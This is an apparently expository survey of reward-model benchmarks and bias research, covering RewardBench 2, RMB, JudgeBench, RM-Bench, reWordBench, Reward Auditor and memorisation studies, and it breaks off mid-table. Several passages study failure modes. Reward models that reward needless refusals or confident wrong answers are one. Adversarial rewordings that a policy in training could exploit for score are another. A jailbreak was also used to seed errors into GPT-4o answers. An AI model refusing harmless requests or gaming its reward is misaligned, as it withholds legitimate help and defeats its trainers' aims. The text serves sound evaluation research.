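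Offering four responses rather than two lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%, but it also lowers the scores of good reward models. Suppose a reward model has a 95% chance of preferring the right response to any single wrong one, or odds of 19 to 1. If we extend the Bradley–Terry formula to four responses and the wrong ones get equal rewards, the chance of picking the right one is 19 / (19 + 3), or 86%. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B fell from 95.0 on the first benchmark to 76.5 on the second. By this rough calculation, the format accounts for about half of the drop and harder items for the rest.

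The Ties domain has questions with many valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines a check that every valid answer is rated above every invalid one with a check that the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among the valid ones. If a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.0 and "brown" 1.8, it passes the first check but fails the second, because the gap between green and brown is only 0.2 while the spread between red and green is 1.0. Under the optimal-policy formula with β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of red over green by about 22,000 and those of green over brown by only about 7, so the policy would learn an arbitrary preference for red much more strongly than it learned that brown is wrong.

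### Scores on RewardBench 2

The published results include these models:

| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Maths | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
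| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

The top model is one of the smallest in the table. Every model scores lowest on precise instruction following, while the best scalar models score near the maximum on safety and focus. Each domain counts equally towards the average, so one of the 160 precise-instruction items affects it about three times as much as one of the 495 focus items.

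*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported a higher average. It used the language model Qwen3.5-27B as a generative judge, which scored 81.1 by itself and 85.0 when it could consult a stored set of criteria, checklists and checking tools. Adding resources specific to each item raised the score to 86.0, but that result is not comparable with the others because the judge had extra evidence.

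Averages from different papers may not cover the same items either. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain, which does not fit its method, and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other five domains to develop the method. Its averages therefore cover only 1,263 of the 1,865 prompts. Leaving Ties out of the table above would widen Skywork's lead over LMUnit from 2.0 points to 4.2.

### RMB and the variety of real requests

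*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts by what the user is trying to do, whereas RewardBench 2 sorts them by the ability they test. It has 49 scenarios, of which 37 test helpfulness and 12 test harmlessness. The helpfulness scenarios belong to 12 broader tasks, such as translation, summarisation, coding and role play. The harmlessness scenarios include violent crime, self-harm, privacy and intellectual property. Most of the roughly 3,200 prompts come from WildChat, and 14 language models of varying strength wrote the responses.

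GPT-4 supplied the labels. For each prompt, it listed five features that a good response should have, then graded each response on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues turned the grades into more than 18,000 preference pairs, leaving out pairs in which the difference was too obvious. They also built lists of responses in which the reward model must score one winner above every loser.

| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
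|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 53.6% | 66.1% | 29.9% |

Three human annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs and agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. GPT-4o agrees with GPT-4's labels more often than the annotators did on both kinds of pair, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet does so on the helpfulness pairs. Above the human agreement rate, a higher score may mean that a model has similar preferences to GPT-4, which could have helped GPT-4o rank first overall.

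The leading reward models were fairly consistent across the helpfulness tasks but much less so across the harmlessness scenarios. They did well on non-violent crime and specialised advice, but all were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual topics, some were more than 70% accurate and others did worse than chance. Some generative judges also gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies, so a low harmlessness score can reflect neutral verdicts rather than wrong ones.

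Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness well. Among the top ten models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off. Choosing models by their overall average tends to produce a negative correlation, since a model that is weak on one goal reaches the top ten only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, the two scores have a positive correlation of about 0.77, though this does not rule out a trade-off among the best models.

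High scores on one benchmark do not always carry over to another. Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models in a single set-up and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between their scores on RewardBench 2 and on other benchmarks, though three of the models were deliberately bad, which makes the agreement look stronger. When models come from different developers, two benchmarks can rank them in opposite orders. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7 on RewardBench 2 but 53.4 on RMB's pairs, where guessing scores 50. The paper's own model, DRM-Multi-8B, which outputs a spread of possible scores for each response, scored 65.6 on RewardBench 2 and 78.0 on RMB's pairs.

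### JudgeBench and hard correctness pairs

A reward model can often identify a wrong answer without following the reasoning, because weak language models tend to write worse prose as well as worse arguments. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) is designed to remove such clues. It starts with difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding that already have an answer key or a set of software tests. GPT-4o answers each question several times, and the question stays in the benchmark only if at least one answer is right and at least one is wrong. Each pair therefore contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the label depends only on correctness.

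The main set has 350 pairs, and a second set has 270 pairs written by Claude, according to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026). Generative judges see each pair in both orders, so favouring the first response does not help them. At release, GPT-4o as a judge did only slightly better than guessing. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the reward models scored between 59% and 64%.

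Much of that difficulty has gone. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.0, and the Skill-RM method with a larger Qwen3.5 model scored 85.2. OpenRS, which used evaluation resources customised for the test, scored 93.1. But QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored only 57.5 in Wang and colleagues' comparison despite its strong average on RewardBench 2, so doing well on RewardBench 2 does not guarantee that a reward model can find mistakes in a hard argument.

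### Two opposite safety errors

On risky requests, a reward model can reward harmful compliance, which trains the policy to help people do damage, or needless refusal, which trains it to refuse any question that contains an alarming word.

To separate these errors, a test needs both harmful requests and requests that only sound harmful. The first RewardBench has both kinds, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026).

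A worked example shows why both are necessary. Suppose a reward model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests moderately well. It scores the right response 1 point above the wrong one on average, and its errors follow the logistic formula. Now suppose its training data also taught it to add 2 points to every refusal:

| Reward model | Accuracy on harmful requests | Accuracy on harmless requests |
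|---|---|---|
| No bonus for refusals | 73% | 73% |
| Bonus of 2 points for refusals | 95% | 27% |

The second model is no better at recognising harm. A test with only harmful requests would nevertheless rank it far above the first.

The safety items in RewardBench 2 have this weakness. Each item pairs one response that declines the request with three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score close to 100%. Some of the correct responses are only partial refusals, because the rubrics don't always require a full one, but the correct response is still the one that withholds something. Skywork's score of 96.7% could therefore reflect either careful judgement or a blanket preference for refusals.

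RMB's harmlessness items are harder to pass with a learned preference for refusals, because some of them compare two harmless responses. Zhou and colleagues point out that a request about violent crime needs a firm refusal, while a message about self-harm also needs care. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.2% on safety in RewardBench 2 but 72.1% on RMB's harmlessness pairs and 56.1% on its lists. The drop on pairs is weak evidence that the model prefers refusals, since a reward model that always agreed with the human annotators would score only about 78% there. To test for this preference, a developer needs the model's accuracy on harmful and harmless requests separately, which an average safety score doesn't show.

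Some test labels favour responses that refuse harmless requests. Land and Bikel found an item in RM-Bench, a benchmark built mainly to test for bias, in which a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers. Both responses misread the question or refuse to help. The chosen one declines to give any guidance and says that games call for respect and sportsmanship. The rejected one mentions a domestic violence hotline but also offers some tips about checkers.

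### Wrong labels and contaminated scores

To find such mistakes systematically, Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench, JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. They used item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. On a sound item, stronger models agree with the label more often than weaker ones, so if they agree less often, the label may be wrong.

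The researchers therefore fitted two curves to every item, one on which an extremely strong model would always agree with the label and another on which it never would. The second curve fitted better for 874 items, about 5% of those they analysed. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the arguments for and against each label and judged 81% of these items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest.

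Strong models can make the same mistake, so a flagged item is worth rechecking but may not be an error. The method also flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers Land and Bikel took to be correct. Still, they reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and confirmed many clear errors.

In RewardBench 2, the method flagged 21% of the precise-instruction items analysed, 10% of the factuality and focus items, 9% of the maths items and 7% of the safety items. If 81% of the flagged precise-instruction labels are bad, a perfect judge that disagreed with all of them would score about 83%. The best published score of 66.3% would then be about 17 points below the practical maximum, rather than 34.

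Land and Bikel trace the errors to three main causes:

- A mechanical rule marks a response as right because it satisfies the letter of an instruction, although another response serves the user better.
- A benchmark copies a mistake from an older one. One JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the answer key that JudgeBench inherited gives 198.7.
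- The item has no single best answer, for example because two options say the same thing.

Manual checks miss some labelling errors. In one maths item from RewardBench 2, the chosen solution confuses two constants, c and C, while a rejected one handles both correctly. None of the generative models' judgements in the study matched the label.

Human-supplied labels also contain errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits the test split of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Of its 8,552 pairs, 450 were suspicious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of those to be mislabelled. At least two of three AI judges agreed on 118 of the errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The estimated number of errors therefore varies fivefold depending on how many judges must agree.

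Wrong labels can also help reveal whether a model was trained on the test labels or on data made in the same way. Such a model may reproduce wrong labels, whereas one that scores responses on their merits should often disagree with them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference tasks, compared with 38% for the other reward models in the study.

This matters for RewardBench 2, where Skywork leads by two points. About 10% of the benchmark's items are flagged. If the 40-point gap (78% versus 38%) also holds for those items, agreeing with suspect labels would raise Skywork's average by about 4 points over a typical rival, about twice its lead.

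Land and Bikel offer two possible explanations. Skywork's developers trained it on about 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and some may overlap with the benchmarks. Or they may have chosen data and model versions that did well on public tests. The training data for this version isn't public, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether the model matches the benchmarks' labelling patterns for some other reason. RewardBench 2's use of unseen prompts does not prevent overlap or selection, because Ai2 has since published those prompts.

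### Conversations, other languages and agents

Zhou and colleagues kept only English prompts for RMB. M-RewardBench is multilingual, but Malik and colleagues note that it draws on the same prompts as the first RewardBench. It can therefore test whether reward models stay accurate in other languages, but it adds few new tasks and may carry over old labelling mistakes.

Many real requests also depend on earlier messages or on a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. A benchmark called IF-RewardBench tests how well judges rank responses in both situations. Its measure, Kendall's correlation, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Chen and colleagues report these results:

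| Model | Single message | Longer conversation | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM | 0.619 | 0.540 | 0.413 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.039 means that Skywork orders about 52% of pairs correctly, even though it has the best published score for precise instructions on RewardBench 2. It does slightly worse on single messages, so the problem is not specific to long conversations. A more likely explanation is that checking one added constraint is much easier than ranking responses by how well they follow a whole set of instructions.

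Long documents pose a similar problem. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), published in November, tests reward models on reports that AI research assistants write. In one task, the reward model must give the best report the highest score. A stricter task requires it to rank all the reports correctly. A random ranking of four reports has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct. A reward model can pass the first task even if it confuses the second-best report with the worst, but such errors matter because reinforcement learning also uses the lower scores.

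Agents need to be judged on their whole sequence of actions. For example, an agent that books a flight may write a polite final message after sending the user's passport details to the wrong website. *ATBench* (2026) tests whether a judge can tell safe from unsafe behaviour in 1,000 trajectories, or records of an agent's steps. It also labels the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the harm that could follow.

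Software generated the trajectories and their first labels, and five researchers from the team that built the benchmark then read all 1,000. They changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but made 165 corrections to the finer labels, in 129 trajectories. Because they helped build the benchmark and could see the existing labels, an independent group might have changed more. The safe-or-unsafe labels also don't rank two safe trajectories by how well they did the job, or two unsafe ones by how much harm they did, and a reward model used to train an agent has to make both comparisons.

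## Testing for bias, and where the biases come from

A reward model is biased if its score depends on features that should not matter, or does not depend on features that should. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of both faults. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. The first explanation correctly presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and it scored 4.48. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, and scored 4.47. The third repeats the mistake but adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it scored 4.66.

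The wrong word lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the empty clause raised it by 0.19. Under the optimal-policy formula with β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the long wrong answer relative to the right one by about 6.

Besides length, such features include formatting, agreement with the user, word choice, and which language model wrote the response. Most of them can sometimes matter, so testers try to change the feature while keeping the quality of the answer fixed.

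### RM-Bench: plain right answers against polished wrong ones

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 529 in maths, 441 in safety, 228 in coding and 129 in general chat. Each comes with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so the wrong ones can't be identified by weaker prose.

For maths and coding, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used answer keys and software tests to sort the responses into right and wrong. For chat, they used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and human annotators confirmed the errors. The safety prompts include 284 harmful requests, for which the right response is a refusal and the wrong one comes from an uncensored model. The other 157, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, only sound harmful, so the wrong response is a needless refusal.

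Every answer then appears in three styles. GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a plain detailed version, and summarised that to make a concise one. In chat, the right answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) in these three styles. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three settings:

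| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same in all three settings. One that only counted words would score close to 100% on Easy and close to 0% on Hard.

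In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The model with the best average score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 46.6% on the Hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing. It scored 28.4% on those in maths and 30.7% on those in coding.

Later models do much better. The table adds two generative judges from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), RM-R1 and BR-RM, and two scalar models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025):

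| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The last model is an experimental version with extra training data. The standard version still scored highest in the comparison that Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, averaging 92.8 over the three settings against 91.5 for their own Skill-RM.

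These scores don't directly show whether a model is no longer influenced by style or has become better at recognising right answers. The Bradley–Terry formula can roughly separate the two effects if we treat all the items as equally difficult. For the 2024 Skywork model, 74.7% on Normal corresponds to a score gap of 1.08 between right and wrong answers. The more polished style adds 1.01 to that gap on Easy and subtracts 1.22 on Hard, so style affects this model's scores about as much as correctness does.

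For the standard V2 model, the gap between right and wrong is 2.94, but polish still adds 0.53 on Easy and subtracts 1.09 on Hard. By this calculation, more than nine tenths of the improvement on Hard came from recognising right answers better. This suggests that the model's preference for polish mostly remains and would decide the ranking again whenever the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* instead interprets the narrower difference between Normal and Hard as a sign of less biased representations. Land and Bikel also found that the model agrees unusually often with suspect benchmark labels, which is another reason for caution about its scores.

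A reward model can also improve on Hard mainly by becoming less biased towards polish. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted a reward model's training pairs to reduce its stylistic bias, then retrained it. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard but fell by 14.0 on Easy and 1.5 on Normal. By the same rough calculation, the value of polish fell from about 1.1 to about 0.4, while the model's ability to tell right from wrong barely changed. A high score on Hard can even come from a bias towards plain answers. SOLAR, an implicit reward model, does better on Hard than on Easy.

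Some reward models that researchers still use do not show this progress. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five scalar models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in September 2026 and found an average of 52.5% on Hard. The original scoring method might give a lower average. The paper reports 44.6% for RM-Mistral-7B, compared with 34.9% in the table, presumably because it averages the items differently.

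### Padding, hedging, agreement and authorship

RM-Bench varies only length and formatting. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for a wider range of biases.

Their length test uses grade-school maths problems. For each problem, they compared a wrong answer with a right one of similar length, then with a padded version of the same right answer. The right answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after it. Padding should not change how often a model scores the right answer higher, but it had a significant effect on all five models. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder, did no better than guessing on the unpadded answers but usually chose the right answer once it was padded. Several newer models became less accurate when the right answer was padded. The developers of these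 newer models had selected training data to remove a bias towards long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

This is compatible with the RM-Bench results, in which newer models still do better when the right answer is the detailed one. RM-Bench's detailed answers contain more information than the concise ones, while padding adds only words. A reward model can reward detail and penalise padding, so a single correlation between length and score would describe it poorly.

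To test the effect of hedging, Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of some answers. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five models reversed the last two, scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training a policy on such scores would encourage it to sound confident whether or not it was right.

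Sycophancy, a bias towards agreeing with the user, is harder to isolate. If a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for help with a travel guide, a sycophantic reward model scores a reply that accepts the error above one that corrects it. But agreement is appropriate when the user is right, so a reward model can identify sycophancy only if it can identify the user's mistake. Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy persists in current reward models. Removing a single direction from a model's internal representation reduced the effects of length and hedging, but was much less effective for sycophancy.

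The five reward models also systematically raised or lowered a response's score according to how closely its style resembled that of specific language models. Malik and colleagues had already found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own model family, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some differences in reward models' values to the base model too.

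### Rewording both answers

A reward model should also keep its ranking when someone rewords both responses. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to items from the first RewardBench. Each transformation should leave the correct ranking unchanged, even if it makes both responses slightly worse.

Some transformations follow a template, such as adding spaces around punctuation or putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases by a language model, and machine translation into Spanish and back. A third group applies to particular subjects. One of these, for example, shortens the variable names in a Python program without changing what the program does.

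Wu and colleagues tested ten scalar and generative reward models that did well on RewardBench, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. All of them lost accuracy when the items were transformed, and some transformations pushed them below chance. The scalar model that did best on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations, so the ranking also depended on the wording.

One transformation revealed a flaw in RewardBench's maths items. The correct solution always puts its final result in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". When the researchers swapped these formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. Because format perfectly predicts correctness in the original items, as length did in the earlier worked example, a reward model can score well without checking the maths.

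The size of the loss depends heavily on the kind of change. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own in the standard way and measured its accuracy before and after the transformations:

| RewardBench category | Original accuracy | Accuracy after transformations | Loss from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
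| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

Outside safety, paraphrasing lowers accuracy much less than the average transformation does. Some of the others are adversarial. One pastes the better response into the prompt and then tells the model to ignore it, and another labels every line of the right program "bad" and every line of the wrong one "good". Users will rarely write such things, but a policy in training might if they raise its score, so these tests are better evidence of what a policy could exploit than of everyday accuracy. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may sometimes have changed the meaning.

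A reward model that scored responses by word count would keep most of its rankings when someone added typos, but it would still be useless. Tests like reWordBench, which measure whether a model is unaffected by irrelevant changes, therefore need to be paired with a test such as RM-Bench's Normal setting, which shows whether the model can detect real differences in quality.

### Testing for a systematic loss of confidence

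Accuracy changes only when a ranking flips. If the score gap between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 2 points to 1, the Bradley–Terry probability of the right answer falls from 88% to 73%, but accuracy stays the same. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) tests for this kind of weakening. It defines a reward model as suitable for a setting if realistic disturbances do not reduce the model's average confidence in the right answers by more than a tolerable amount.

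For each preference pair, they calculate the model's confidence in the chosen response before and after a disturbance. If d is the fall in confidence for one pair and n is the number of pairs, the test statistic is

t = mean(d) / (standard deviation(d) / √n)

and the effect size is

e = mean(d) / standard deviation(d)

The next step is to estimate how likely a t this large would be by chance. If the disturbance has no systematic effect, a fall in confidence should be as likely as an equal rise. A program therefore flips the sign of each difference at random and recalculates t, repeating this B times. If c of the recalculated values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). A reward model fails if the p-value is below the chosen threshold and the effect size is above a margin set by the tester. Because each model faces ten such tests, Zang and colleagues also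 adjust the thresholds to limit the share of false alarms.

Five of the ten disturbances alter the prompt by adding emphatic punctuation, odd spacing, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link, or typos. The other five alter the responses by lengthening them, adding Markdown, substituting synonyms, translating them, or both translating and restructuring them.

Zang and colleagues ran the test on 26 reward models with items from RM-Bench and concluded that 21 were unsuitable on the chat part. Changing the responses generally did more harm than changing the prompts, and translation and synonyms did the most. Only four models showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the changes. Translation lowered the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with an effect size of 0.549. If each of the 129 chat prompts supplied one pair, t would be about 6.2, far beyond what chance would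 produce. The model's confidence rose, however, when the responses were made longer or given Markdown formatting.

An effect size of this kind measures how consistent a fall in confidence is, not how large it is, so a developer also needs to know the average fall. For example, if confidence falls by 2 percentage points on average with a standard deviation of 4, the effect size is 0.5, although hardly any rankings would change.

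The comparison between subjects is also hard to interpret. Zang and colleagues found far fewer problems in maths and coding than in chat and safety, and describe reward models as robust in objective domains. But many of the same models scored close to chance on RM-Bench's maths and coding items. A model that starts with only 50% confidence in the right answer has little confidence to lose, so some of this stability may be due to the models' poor accuracy in these subjects.

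The researchers also checked whether the losses affect training. They selected five reward models with low risk on the chat test and five with high risk. With each, they trained two policies from the same Llama 3 8B model, one on clean prompts and one with disturbances added. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to ignore style. The higher the reward model's risk, the less often the policy trained with disturbances won, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The correlation is strong, but it comes from only ten reward models, and choosing them from the two ends of the scale tends to exaggerate it.

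### What reward models memorise

These tests detect biases in finished reward models but don't explain how training produces them. A model may learn a general rule that is too crude, such as "longer is better". It may also memorise individual comparisons that break the rule, which lowers the training loss without correcting the rule. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) looks for both.

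Their measure is counterfactual memorisation. For a given preference pair, it is

average probability of the right choice when the pair is in the training data − average probability when it is not

Suppose reward models give the chosen response an average probability of 0.95 if they have trained on the pair and 0.35 if they haven't. Memorisation is then 0.60, because the models get the pair right only if they have trained on it. With averages of 0.95 and 0.93, memorisation is 0.02, because the models get the pair right either way. Averages of 0.40 and 0.38 also give 0.02, although both are below 0.5, so Verhoeven and colleagues also examine the two averages separately.

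To estimate these averages, they trained the same kind of reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other 5. They kept each person's comparisons together, so a model could not learn someone's taste from their other choices.

The data came from two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots. PRISM supplied about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, who rated responses from 1 to 100. In the first turn of each conversation, the responses came from a pool of 21 language models. The English part of the Community dataset supplied 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, and one language model wrote all its responses.

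The researchers then measured 84 features of each response, including its length, emotional tone and politeness, whether it complied with the request, and whether it accepted the user's framing. They also included the datasets' information about users, ratings and authorship. They trained a small neural network to predict the memorisation results from the differences between the two responses, and used a method called SHAP to calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The features accounted for between a third and two thirds of the variation in those results.

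Verhoeven and colleagues found that the models memorised the pairs that were easy for people to judge. The models did better on training pairs when a person's ratings of the two responses were further apart, but on unseen pairs the size of the difference hardly helped, except at the extremes. The researchers argue that a good reward model would do the opposite, working out the obvious cases from general rules and memorising only the subtle ones. They think the models memorised easy pairs because widening the gap between the model's scores on a clear-cut pair is a safe way to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss.

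Part of the PRISM result follows from the training method, because the PRISM loss took the size of the rating difference into account. The same pattern appeared in the Community models, whose loss had no such term. However, Community users only picked their favourite response, so the researchers had to estimate preference strength from cases where several people answered the same prompt.

The second finding is that the reward model learned shortcuts specific to one dataset. On PRISM, the strongest influence on it was which language model had written each response. The reward model wasn't given the models' names but could recognise their writing styles, and its ranking of the 21 models was close to the users' own. This helped when a popular model had written the better response, but when a popular model had written the worse one, accuracy on unseen pairs fell sharply and the reward model had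 to memorise the exception. In RLHF, the same policy writes all the responses to a prompt, so a reward model that relies on authorship loses its most useful clue when policy training begins.

Authorship could not matter in the Community data, where the models did much worse on unseen comparisons by people with no education beyond secondary school. Almost all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between them and other users in topics or command of English. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised an artefact of how the dataset was collected. These people may also have wanted different things from a chatbot, in which case the models failed to generalise to a group of users rather than picking up an artefact.

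Third, the models rely too heavily on length and compliance. On unseen pairs, they favoured longer, more complex responses and those that did what the user asked. When the chosen response was short or a refusal, they usually ranked the pair correctly only if it had been in their training data. A separate analysis of the models' internal representations of PRISM responses found the same pattern. The most memorised pairs often had very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word.

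The reward model learns "longer is better" as a rule and memorises the exceptions, so its high accuracy on the training data hides the bias. On new data, it applies only the rule. A bias towards rewarding compliance is particularly worrying for safety, since a model that has memorised certain refusals may not recognise when an unfamiliar request calls for one.

Agreement with the user did not follow this pattern. The three sycophancy features had little influence overall. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question, so these reward models had not learned to favour agreement in general. Fein and colleagues did find sycophancy in larger models trained on other data, so it may depend more on the training data than length bias does.

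These results are all associations. To show that a feature causes memorisation, researchers would have to alter the feature, or the model's internal representation of it, and see whether memorisation changes.

### When a preference for style is a bias

People care about style, so a reward model that ignored it would predict their choices badly. Oprea and Bâra point out that annotators also differ, with some valuing detailed explanations and others favouring strict refusals or helpful redirection. In their study of the HH-RLHF dataset, features such as length and refusal had weak effects alone but influenced preferences in combination. Removing the effect of length everywhere would therefore discard information about what people want.

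RM-Bench avoids much of this difficulty by setting style against correctness. Someone who loves bullet points may still not want the wrong answer to a maths problem. Fein and colleagues set a similar standard, under which a reward model may take length into account as long as this doesn't make it choose a wrong answer over a right one.

Even this standard is hard to apply to some of RM-Bench's chat items, where a right answer of about 40 tokens may be paired with a wrong one of nearly 500. If the long answer contains much useful information and one false detail, some users could reasonably prefer it. Summarising removes content as well as style, so comparing the Easy and Hard settings does not perfectly isolate the effect of style.

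When two answers are both correct and differ only in formatting, the natural test for bias is to see which one people choose. If 60% choose the formatted version, a score gap of about 0.41 matches their preference, and a larger gap exaggerates it. If the gap persists on requests where people want plain text, the reward model is biased even if its average gap is right.

Available data suggest that reward models commonly exaggerate biases in their training data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier work in which the longer response was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and reward models trained on such data turned this mild tendency into a strong correlation between length and score. Those percentages correspond to score gaps of 0.24 to 0.53. On RM-Bench, the 2024 Skywork model scored polished responses about 1.1 higher, equivalent to choosing the polished version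 75% of the time. These gaps are not strictly comparable, because the stylistic differences in RM-Bench are larger than those between typical responses.

Liu, Miao and colleagues built another test, Arena-StyleConflict, from ordinary users' votes for the shorter or less formatted of two answers. Their five reward models agreed with the voters in 20% to 51% of cases, with an average of 33%. These low scores don't establish bias, because the test leaves out votes for the longer or more formatted answer. If 60% of people preferred the longer of two equally good answers, a reward model that always chose the longer one would agree with the majority but score zero on a test made only of the minority's votes. To show bias, a tester needs both kinds of vote, and needs to check whether the reward model chooses the longer or more formatted answer more often than people do.

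### From small models to larger ones

Verhoeven and colleagues mostly used a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and updated about 2% as many parameters as the full model has. To study memorisation, they also trained for three times longer than necessary, which lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. Stopping earlier would probably reduce memorisation, while updating all the weights would probably increase it.

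Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The two models memorised largely the same pairs, and the same kinds of feature mattered most. The bigger model memorised slightly more and was hardly any better on unseen pairs. This supports the findings for small models, but they draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

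The Skywork-Reward-V2 series gives some idea of what happens with size, because its standard models share the same 26 million training pairs:

| Base model | Normal | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
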